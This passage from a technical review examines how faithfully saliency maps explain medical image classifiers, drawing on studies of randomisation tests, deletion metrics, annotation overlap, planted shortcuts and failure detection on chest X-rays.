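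Arun and colleagues then ran the randomisation test. A method passed if its maps from the trained and random networks were less alike than the trained network's maps of two different patients. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI, the method that agreed best with the radiologists, failed on both, so it was also one of the least sensitive to what the network had learned. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed for Adebayo and colleagues, passed on both. This may be partly because chest X-rays look much alike. If maps of different patients are also fairly similar, a method can pass even when its maps from the trained and random networks differ only moderately.

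They also checked repeatability by training the same type of network twice and comparing the two sets of maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. On pneumothorax, the saliency methods scored from 0.176 to 0.643, compared with 0.976 for two networks trained to locate the disease. On pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.836, slightly above the locating networks' 0.802, but the worst method scored only 0.270. When the two networks had different designs, XRAI's score fell to 0.487 on pneumothorax and 0.754 on pneumonia.

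All eight methods failed at least one test, but not every failure shows that a map misrepresented its network. Two separately trained networks may use different evidence, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge, and in that case faithful maps should differ. Whatever the cause, one low score is a weak basis for judging a type of network. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained networks five times on chest X-rays, changing only the random starting weights, and the IoU with expert annotations varied substantially between runs.

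In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024), Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested whether saliency maps change when predictions do. They altered X-rays so slightly that two radiologists, shown 270 pairs, picked out the altered images less than 44.8% of the time. Some alterations aimed to change the prediction but not the map, and others to change the map but not the prediction. A summary of the method, *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023), defines PSC as the correlation between how much the prediction changes and how much the map changes. The best of seven saliency methods reached a PSC of only 0.25 for the first kind of alteration and 0.12 for the second. Zhang and colleagues could also lower the AUC of a commercial prototype by 8.6% without affecting its saliency maps.

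These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for alterations that would stop the map and the prediction from changing together. The figures don't measure how often this happens on ordinary X-rays. A low correlation also doesn't always mean that a map is unfaithful. In a linear classifier, the gradient map is the list of weights. It describes the classifier exactly, yet it stays the same for every image, however much the prediction changes. Zhang and colleagues do show that a user can't rely on the map to reveal that something has changed the prediction.

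Results also vary with the type of image. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) studied musculoskeletal diagnoses. XRAI and Integrated Gradients, which had failed the randomisation test on both sets of chest X-rays, passed the sensitivity test, though again no method met all four of the study's criteria. A clinic therefore can't choose a saliency method from published results alone and has to test the method on its own classifier.

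### Removing what the map highlights

A deletion test measures more directly whether the highlighted parts matter. It removes parts of the image in order of saliency, starting with the highest, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. With a faithful map, confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the parts in the same order, so confidence should rise quickly. If $p(k)$ is the confidence after removing or restoring a share $k$ of the image, the score is the area under the curve:

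$$A = \int_0^1 p(k)\,dk$$

A good map has a low area for deletion and a high one for insertion.

Removing part of an image normally means putting something else in its place. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examined how much the replacement matters, using a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes attention weights that determine how much information passes between them. This allows attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the computation instead of replacing its pixels, and which convolutional networks can't do. The table gives the deletion area for three saliency methods and for removing patches in random order.

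| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every saliency method does about as badly as random order, probably because the classifier had not been trained on such patches and failed as soon as a few appeared, wherever they were. The areas of about 0.35 are close to the one-third confidence of a guess among three classes. With attention masking, the same maps are clearly better than random. An expert who tested only with black patches might wrongly discard a useful saliency method.

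In the insertion test with attention masking, Grad-CAM (0.637) and Gradient Attention Rollout (0.621) also scored well above random order (0.505). Most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their deletion scores differed considerably, so a map's plausibility to a doctor did not indicate its faithfulness. Poolpol and colleagues tested a single classifier with an accuracy of only 57%, and the methods may rank differently elsewhere. The effect of the replacement is a reason for caution beyond this study. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a study of brain tumours and COVID-19, random masks sometimes beat established saliency methods on a similar test.

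The meaning of a low overlap score also depends on which class the map is for. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps for the three classes into one, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random order. Some popular maps for vision transformers are not specific to any class. Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights through the layers to trace how information flows from each patch, but a patch can pass on much information without being evidence for "malignant" over "benign". Attention Rollout's deletion area was 0.413. A low overlap score from such a map may mean only that the map covers everything the network processed, including evidence for other diagnoses.

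### When researchers know which region mattered

Overlap with an annotation can test a saliency method fairly if something other than the map has confirmed that the model used the annotated region. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, assembled such cases in May 2026. Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in words. Xiong and colleagues asked six of them whether an X-ray showed evidence of a particular finding, and kept a case only if it met three conditions:

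- The model answered correctly.
- The answer flipped after image-editing software removed the finding from the annotated box.
- The answer stayed the same after the software edited the rest of the X-ray.

This left 1,880 cases in which the models answered directly and 2,060 in which they first reasoned in writing. The annotated region was shown to matter in these cases, so a low overlap score mostly indicates a fault in the saliency method.

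The scores were still low. For direct answers, Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 34% on one dataset, 20% on another and 9% on the third. Occlusion scored 22%, 21% and 14%. On the first dataset, the best of the 11 existing methods reached 39%, but its ground truth coverage was 99.9% and its saliency coverage was 39%, which is what marking nearly the whole X-ray would give. None of the existing methods clearly beat a map with no information by IoU on this dataset, though Occlusion's saliency coverage of 60% suggests that its maps contained some information.

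The cut-off was again part of the problem. When Xiong and colleagues tuned it separately for each method and model, average IoU rose from 13% to 26% for Integrated Gradients and from 20% to 26% for occlusion. Their own method, MedFocus, reached 38%. It blacks out named anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the heart, and reports the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. Its list of regions comes from the first dataset, which may have helped it on that dataset.

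Xiong and colleagues discarded correct answers that didn't meet both editing conditions. On the first dataset, a medical model called MedGemma-4B answered 58% of the questions correctly, but only about a third of those answers met both conditions. A general model, Gemma3-4B, answered 85% correctly, but fewer than one in twenty of those answers met both. For many of the discarded answers, low overlap would correctly indicate that the model didn't depend on the annotated region. The design of the questions probably contributed to this. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a model inclined to say "yes" would often be right without using the finding.

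### When the annotation is incomplete

Editing can't reveal whether evidence outside the annotation is valid. Xiong and colleagues point out that their conditions may exclude cases that depend on the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Radiologists use this ratio to recognise an enlarged heart. A box around the heart leaves out the chest wall, so a classifier that measures the ratio correctly will get a lower overlap score. The same may happen to a melanoma classifier that uses the skin around a lesion.

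Other evidence outside the annotation is harder to judge. Arun and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax and which often extend far beyond the annotated area. A tube is good evidence that the patient has or had a pneumothorax. But a hospital that wants to find untreated cases needs a classifier that works before anyone has inserted a tube, so for that purpose the tube is a shortcut. Whether a low score is acceptable can therefore depend on how the classifier will be used.

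An annotation may also mark evidence for only one of the possible classes. In the drowning study, the technologists marked signs of drowning, such as fluid in the airways. In one scan of a drowned person, VGG16 wrongly predicted "not drowned" based on dry airways and cavities that resembled them. Dry airways are plausible evidence against drowning, but the technologists had no reason to mark them. Saliency for a negative prediction may therefore fall outside every annotation even if the classifier used sensible evidence.

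Annotators also disagree about how much to mark. One of the four technologists marked significantly smaller areas than the other three, which lowered the IoU and saliency coverage of all three networks on the original maps. The difference remained after an experienced supervisor commented on every annotation and the technologists revised them. The researchers kept all four versions, reasoning that different annotations could all be correct.

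Recording where experts look avoids the need for an outline but has its own problems. In *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 22 clinicians and 22 non-clinicians as they viewed photographs of faces, some of people with genetic conditions. They compared the gaze of the clinicians who recognised that a person had a condition with a classifier's occlusion maps, after cutting the maps so that both covered equal areas. The mean IoU over nine photographs was 0.15, which a difference in size can't explain because the areas were equal. The classifier was also accurate, and separated affected from unaffected people in all 16 photographs of the experiment.

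The IoU between the areas that successful clinicians and successful non-clinicians looked at was only 0.47, and it fell to 0.34 when Duong and colleagues kept only the areas that drew the most attention. So two groups of people can reach the same correct answer while looking at rather different parts of a face. People also look at some features out of habit and can notice others without looking straight at them, so their gaze doesn't show exactly which evidence they used.

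### Finding out which explanation applies

An expert can often narrow down the explanation for a low overlap score by running the classifier again with the annotated region hidden, and then with only the salient area outside it hidden.

| Hiding the annotated region | Hiding the salient area outside it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the prediction | No effect | The map misreports the classifier |
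| No effect | Changes the prediction | The classifier relies on something outside the annotation |
| Changes the prediction | Changes the prediction | The classifier needs both |
| No effect | No effect | Either region is enough, or the classifier uses something else |

If neither change has an effect, hiding both regions together can show whether either one alone was enough to support the classifier's answer. In every case the expert should also hide an unrelated area of the same size, because the classifier may be reacting to the editing itself. Xiong and colleagues included this control for MedFocus and found that blacking out the region MedFocus had selected lowered the probability of the original answer far more than blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere.

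If the classifier does rely on something outside the annotation, more computation won't show whether that is a mistake. A medical expert, preferably one who hasn't seen the original outline, has to judge whether the area contains valid evidence. For InResV2, the researchers could hide the marked signs of drowning in one test and the rest of the scan in another. If its predictions changed only when the marked signs were hidden, its low IoU would be due to inaccurate saliency maps.

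## Shortcuts that a high overlap score can hide

A classifier can have a high overlap score and still rely on a shortcut. The shortcut may lie inside the annotated region, or the classifier may use the wrong property of the right region. A colour cast changes the whole image, so its effect may be spread too thinly to stand out on a saliency map. Maps can also fail to highlight a blurred background. If none of the inspected images contain the artifact that the classifier relies on, no map can highlight it.

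### Shortcuts inside the annotation

Any highlighted area inside an annotation counts as a match, even if it shows an object that isn't part of the disease. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) gives the example of atelectasis classifiers that use heart-monitor cables as a shortcut. These cables run across the chest, so one may pass over the collapsed part of the lung that a radiologist has outlined. If the classifier uses that stretch of cable, saliency coverage will be high. The same can happen when a surgeon's ink mark crosses a mole. A more precise outline doesn't help, because the artifact lies on top of the lesion.

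Even without an artifact, a classifier can use the wrong property of a lesion. Suppose one clinic's camera makes moles look redder, and that clinic treats most of the melanoma patients. A classifier that relies on redness and one that relies on uneven pigmentation could both produce maps that cover the mole and have the same IoU. An expert could tell them apart by recolouring the mole.

### Shortcuts spread over the whole image

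A shortcut that affects every pixel can have a large total effect but a tiny effect at each pixel. In an invented example, a melanoma classifier's score is the average darkness of the lesion plus the average darkness of the whole photograph. The second part is a shortcut, because the clinic with the most melanoma patients happens to take darker photographs. For an image of 10,000 pixels with a lesion $G$ of 1,600 pixels, where $x_u$ is the darkness of pixel $u$ and $\Omega$ is the whole image, the score is

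$$S = \frac{1}{1{,}600}\sum_{u \in G} x_u + \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{u \in \Omega} x_u$$

A classifier can use the darkness of the whole photograph as a shortcut, giving it as much weight as the darkness of the lesion, and still get perfect overlap scores. In one example, the gradient map has a value of 0.0001 at each pixel outside the lesion and 0.000725 at each pixel inside it. A cut-off at one standard deviation above the mean, about 0.00043, keeps exactly the lesion, so IoU and both coverage scores are 1. Enrichment, which needs no cut-off, falls from 6.25 without the shortcut to 3.6 with it. But 3.6 still looks like a good score, and an expert has no shortcut-free version of the classifier to compare it with.

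### Classifiers with a planted shortcut

To find out whether saliency maps reveal shortcuts, researchers need classifiers whose shortcuts they already know. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained such classifiers for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray (bone age), grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. For each task, they added an artifact to the training images of one class. In the hand X-ray task, they added a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to images in the pre-puberty class.

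They confirmed that a classifier relied on the artifact by computing its spurious score. They took images without the artifact that the classifier did not assign to class $j$, the class that had the artifact in training. They then added the artifact and counted how often the prediction changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat y(x_{\text{with artifact}}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

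Here $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class for image $x$. A classifier counted as relying on the artifact if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts. The results therefore describe extreme cases. When Nauta and colleagues pasted a coloured patch into malignant test images, their melanoma network would have scored about 0.78 for "benign", assuming no predictions changed in the opposite direction. It would fall into neither group, although its shortcut was serious.

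Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps by structural similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They used these measures:

- **Known signal:** the shortcut classifier's map of an image with the artifact, compared with an ideal map that marks only the artifact. A high value means that the map would confirm an expert's suspicion.
- **Cause for concern:** the shortcut classifier's map of an image without the artifact, compared with a normal classifier's map of the same image. A high value means that an expert who sees only such images gets no warning.
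- **False alarm:** the two classifiers' maps of an image with the artifact. A high value means that the normal classifier also seems to use the artifact. A second version compares the normal classifier's map with the ideal map.

The table gives the results for bone age. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the image.

| Artifact and measure | Better if | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
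|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | High | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | Low | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | Low | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

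All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the classifier used it. Similarity to the ideal map was only 0.09 to 0.21 higher for shortcut classifiers than for normal ones. On dog photographs, gradient maps matched the ideal map better for normal classifiers (0.76) than for shortcut classifiers (0.71). An expert who sees a highlighted tag therefore has a reason to test the classifier, but can't conclude that it uses the tag.

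Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that maps of images without the tag don't reveal the shortcut, but their results support this less clearly. For three of the four methods, the maps from shortcut and normal classifiers were only weakly similar. That difference doesn't necessarily reveal a shortcut, since Arun and colleagues found large differences between the maps of two networks trained in the same way. Adebayo and colleagues don't report a comparison between pairs of normal classifiers, which would have shown how much difference to expect without a shortcut.

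The maps mostly missed the blur, even though the classifiers relied on it. It is unclear how badly they failed, because an appendix table lists similarities to the ideal map of 0.49 to 0.92 for a bone-age classifier trained on blur, and the discrepancy isn't explained there. Using named or automatically segmented regions may not solve the problem either. When the researchers ran segmentation software on images with artifacts, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

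For visible artifacts, they advise making maps of images that contain the suspected artifact, for the class it is supposed to indicate. If a tag pushes the classifier towards "pre-puberty", a map for another class may not show it.

### Maps that follow bright objects

A later experiment suggests why normal classifiers cause false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The watermark was a shortcut only in the first version. Networks trained on that version had an AUC of 0.92 on similar images, but 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

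Clark and colleagues then measured enrichment in the watermarked area with five saliency methods. Enrichment was about 2 when an image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whichever version the network had trained on. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or equally common in both classes explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in enrichment. They also reversed how the files encode brightness, so that dark pixels had the highest numbers. The pictures stayed the same and the networks performed about as well as before, but with some methods the watermark now reduced the saliency of the area it covered.

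If a map follows brightness or contrast, a dark mole on pale skin may get a high overlap score even if the classifier mostly uses something else. However, some of the saliency on the watermarks may have been faithful, because watermarks did affect networks that had never seen one. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when test images contained a watermark. The study also didn't test Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion.

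### Two hundred people judge a dog-breed classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. Of these, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 said they were very familiar with the field, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. About half had trained a model. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

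Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only predictions. A third group saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as floppy ears or a tag. A fourth group saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Shortcut classifier, not told | Shortcut classifier, told |
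|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who weren't told about the shortcut did not conclusively reject the defective classifiers, whichever explanation method they used. With explanations, they rated these classifiers significantly lower than people who saw only predictions did. But their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital would want its reviewers to reject a classifier that reads tags. Influential training images produced the same median for normal and defective classifiers, so they may just have made people more cautious. Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only those using TCAV rejected the defective classifiers. TCAV tests each concept separately, so someone first has to think of the artifact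 and collect examples of it.

The paper doesn't report whether experienced participants judged better than the others. People with machine learning experience might do better because they expect shortcuts, but they wouldn't know from that experience which objects in an X-ray are valid evidence. A radiologist knows that a hospital tag isn't evidence of a child's development, and that a chest drain appears only after treatment. But radiologists are used to ignoring tags and cables, so they may not consider that a classifier might use them.

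Neither kind of expertise helps much with signals that people can't see. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) that networks can predict sex and race from brain scans, which clinicians generally can't do reliably. The dermatologist who rejected the melanoma classifier had help from Shared Interest, which had grouped the images whose saliency fell outside the lesion. Shortcuts inside the lesion's outline would not have appeared in that group.

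### Information in the maps that people miss

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that saliency maps contain more information about shortcuts than the measures of Adebayo and colleagues suggest. When they replaced the saliency maps with random noise in a test on simple shapes, the noise still scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure and 0.996 on the cause-for-concern measure. Scores on these measures are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline for each type of map.

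As an alternative, Cardozo and colleagues train a second classifier to predict from a saliency map whether the network behind it uses a shortcut. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the second classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each kind. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

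With Integrated Gradients maps of simple flat shapes, the score was 0.80 when the artifact was a small square in the corner, 0.83 when it was a stripe and 0.72 when it was noise spread over the whole image. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, all three scores were at least 0.98. The second classifier did almost as well on three-dimensional shapes that had no artifact and belonged to a class that had never appeared with it, but its accuracy on flat shapes of this kind was only 0.59 to 0.69. A person looking at the maps of the three-dimensional shapes would have seen no obvious sign of a shortcut.

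So maps of artifact-free images can contain traces of a shortcut, even one that has no specific location in an image. But the researchers trained the second classifier on 140 networks they knew to be normal or defective, and they trained a new one for each artifact. A hospital with a single melanoma classifier and no idea what its shortcut might be can't do the same. The images were also much simpler than medical ones, so the scores may not be near-perfect on medical images.

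### Better overlap without better generalisation

If high overlap showed that a classifier used valid evidence, training it to focus on the annotated area should make it work better on new data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (preprint 2019, final version 2021). For an enlarged heart, 90% of the healthy training patients came from one hospital dataset and 90% of the sick ones from another. For pneumonia, 90% of the positive training images had the same view (the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest). The test images reversed these patterns, so a classifier that relied on the hospital or the view would often be wrong.

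They compared ordinary training with five methods that use a mask, which is the region the classifier is supposed to use:

- Masked training scrambles the pixels outside the mask.
- GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons add a penalty for saliency outside the mask.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal activations for the normal image and for a copy with the outside scrambled.
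- Adversarial training has a similar aim, but uses a second network that tries to tell the two sets of activations apart.

The masks for pneumonia were boxes around the disease, while the mask for an enlarged heart was only a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The researchers gave each salient region the same number of pixels as the mask, so differences in size didn't distort the IoU. The table uses gradient maps.

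| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, data without the shortcut | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

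The pneumonia results show most clearly that overlap scores can mislead. GradMask raised the IoU to 0.17, matching a classifier trained and tested on data without the shortcut, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. ActDiff had the best AUC of the five methods, even though its IoU was slightly lower than with ordinary training. A hospital choosing by overlap would have picked GradMask over ActDiff. For an enlarged heart, GradMask and ActDiff improved both measures, but masked training had the highest AUC of the methods trained with the shortcut, despite one of the lowest IoUs.

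Viviano and colleagues suggest that some shortcuts lay inside the masks. The average X-rays from the two views differed in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso, so a box around pneumonia would also contain signs of which view was used. A penalty on saliency outside the box can't stop the classifier from using those signs. The study is good evidence that overlap can improve without the classifier becoming more reliable. But it used small training sets, one type of network and an unusually severe reversal between training and testing, so it is weaker evidence of how often this happens with ordinary classifiers.

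In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed small pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and linked each type of clothing to a shortcut: a coloured square, a kind of background or a colour cast over the whole image. Methods that acted directly on the saliency map raised the average share of saliency inside the clothing by up to 14 percentage points. When the shortcut no longer predicted the label, these methods raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while training on copies that showed only the clothing raised it by up to 4.8 points.

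That approach worked best for squares and backgrounds, which disappear when everything around the clothing is hidden. It helped less with colour casts, because the clothing keeps the colour. Dembinsky and colleagues explain the gap between overlap and accuracy by Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A clinic should therefore ask whether a developer used annotations to shape the saliency maps during training. If so, a high overlap score is much weaker evidence that the classifier uses the lesion.

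### Planted shortcuts in medical images

Recent tests on medical images have looked for signs of shortcuts without relying on annotations. Boland and colleagues attached small classifiers to successive layers of a network and measured how confident the predictions were at each layer. They tested chest X-rays, skin lesions and simulated brain scans, and found that localised and diffuse shortcuts affected the layers differently. They then used a second network, trained on a small unbiased set of images, to guide the first one layer by layer. This often brought performance close to that of a network trained on unbiased data, but assembling the small set requires enough knowledge of the likely biases.

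Achara and colleagues studied shortcuts linked to a patient's sex by comparing the classifier under test with two other networks, one trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex and one trained to predict sex. For each network, software divides the images into regions, ranks each image's regions by mean saliency, and takes each region's median rank over all images. If the tested classifier uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should be closer to the sex network's than the balanced classifier's ranking is.

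They tested the method on chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs and on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. The correlations between rankings reflected how strongly sex and disease went together in the training data, and could distinguish localised shortcuts from diffuse ones. The method can link a shortcut to a region that a doctor would also consider relevant, whereas an overlap score would count the classifier's use of that region as a success. However, the method needs a record of each patient's sex and enough data to train a balanced classifier, and it finds only shortcuts linked to the attribute that the user chose.

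Changing the suspected feature and checking whether the prediction changes can reveal a shortcut without saliency maps. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the view of the X-ray was correlated with fluid around the lungs. Accuracy on test images with the same bias couldn't reveal the shortcut, but artificial versions of the X-rays with a different view could. With the strongest bias, predictions changed at a rate of 0.593, which fell to 0.115 after the researchers added such images to the training data. The artificial images are only approximate, because the method assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the recorded features and the image. According to the paper, this assumption is probably false for real data.

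## Whether overlap shows which individual predictions are wrong

Even after a clinic has accepted a classifier, its doctors would like a warning when an individual prediction is probably wrong. A saliency map could provide one if predictions were less reliable when the map fell outside the lesion. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a large number of chest X-rays and found that the maps added almost nothing to what the classifier's own confidence already showed.

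### Failure detection

Failure detection means scoring each prediction by how likely it is to be correct and sending low-scoring predictions to a person. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) evaluate such scores with a failure-detection AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong predictions tend to score higher than correct ones.

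The classifier's confidence is the obvious score to try, and it doesn't have to be accurate as a percentage. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two classifiers that made identical predictions. The first had confidence values that matched its accuracy, while the second had the same values compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1, so it seemed nearly certain about everything. Both had a failure-detection AUC of 0.82, because AUC depends only on the order of the values, which compression doesn't change. A clinic using the second classifier would only need a higher cut-off to flag the same predictions.

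Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six collections of medical images. None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat the plain softmax probability of the predicted class, and failure-detection AUCs were above 0.75 on every collection. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, also found that a simple softmax score performed best overall. A saliency map is therefore useful as a warning only if it adds information to the softmax score, which classifiers already produce.

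Confidence scores still miss many wrong predictions, especially on unfamiliar images. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) studied wrong predictions made with high confidence, called silent failures. They discarded predictions one at a time, starting with the least confident, and averaged the error rate of the remaining predictions over all the steps. For skin lesions, this average was 0.5% when the test images resembled the training images and 49.3% on types of keratosis that the training images didn't include. Some confidence scores also worked at one hospital but not at another. One score beat all the others when the new site was a cancer centre in New York, but did poorly when it was a hospital in Barcelona.

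### A check that needs no radiologist

The usual overlap scores can't be used to flag wrong predictions as they are made, because they need an expert's annotation. A radiologist who has outlined the disease on a patient's X-ray has already made the diagnosis, and a false positive has no disease to outline. Chapagai and colleagues therefore replaced the annotation with a region that software can find in any chest X-ray. They used a program to outline the lungs and heart, enclosed the outlines in one convex shape, extended it at the lower corners, where fluid collects, and widened it slightly. Their score was the enrichment of saliency in this region.

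On average, 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists annotated lay inside the region, so a map that highlights the disease will nearly always score well, but so will many other maps. If the region fills half of the image and contains 80% of the saliency, enrichment is 1.6, whether the saliency lies on a tumour or a healthy rib. The check could expose a prediction based on a hospital tag in the corner, but not one based on the wrong part of the chest.

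The researchers trained two classifiers on NIH X-rays: DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They tested both on 25,554 X-rays, of which 21,834 came from other NIH patients, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each combination of an X-ray and a possible finding counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per classifier. A classifier flagged a finding when its probability $p$ exceeded a threshold $t$ tuned on NIH images. The measure of confidence was the size of the margin between the two on a logarithmic scale:

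$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the classifier and the site. The mix of errors also differed between hospitals. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs above most others (AUC 0.83), but with the NIH threshold it caught only 0.8% of them, compared with 42.4% at NIH. A warning about individual predictions would be most useful in a situation like this.

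Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses before the analysis. They expected maps for the same finding to be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, and maps of false positives to be less concentrated than maps of true positives. They also expected enrichment and confidence together to detect failures at the new hospitals better than confidence alone.

### What the maps added

On the Stanford images, both classifiers' Grad-CAM maps had much lower hit rates than the radiologists at locating disease. The hit rate also depended heavily on the disease. DenseNet-121's maps scored 0.964 for enlarged hearts in the NIH images and 0.053 for pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung) in the Hanoi images.

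The first hypothesis held only in part. For DenseNet-121, the maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. They didn't become more concentrated for any finding. For ViT-B/16, overall enrichment rose at Stanford. Lower enrichment didn't mean worse performance. DenseNet-121's average AUC for the same ten findings was higher in Hanoi (0.893) than at NIH (0.829). A hospital can learn from a change in the maps that its images differ from the training images, but not whether the predictions have become less reliable.

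The next table gives the failure-detection AUC for flagged findings. The combined detector uses the margin and the agreement between the predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image. The researchers fitted it to half of the NIH test patients, once with enrichment and once without, and tested it on everyone else.

| Classifier and site | Wrong flags | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Combined, without enrichment | Combined, with enrichment |
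|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 65% | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 49% | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 63% | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment was close to chance at identifying wrong predictions for every classifier and site except DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. Adding enrichment to the combined detector made almost no difference or made it worse. Across both classifiers and all three sites, the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011. This bound is stronger evidence than a failure to find an effect, because it limits how large an effect the study could have missed.

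Enrichment from other saliency methods also failed to show which predictions were wrong. On a subset of the X-rays, LIME and SHAP maps gave ViT-B/16 a failure-detection AUC between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. These methods were a useful check because Grad-CAM worked poorly on the transformer, where it agreed only weakly with LIME and SHAP.

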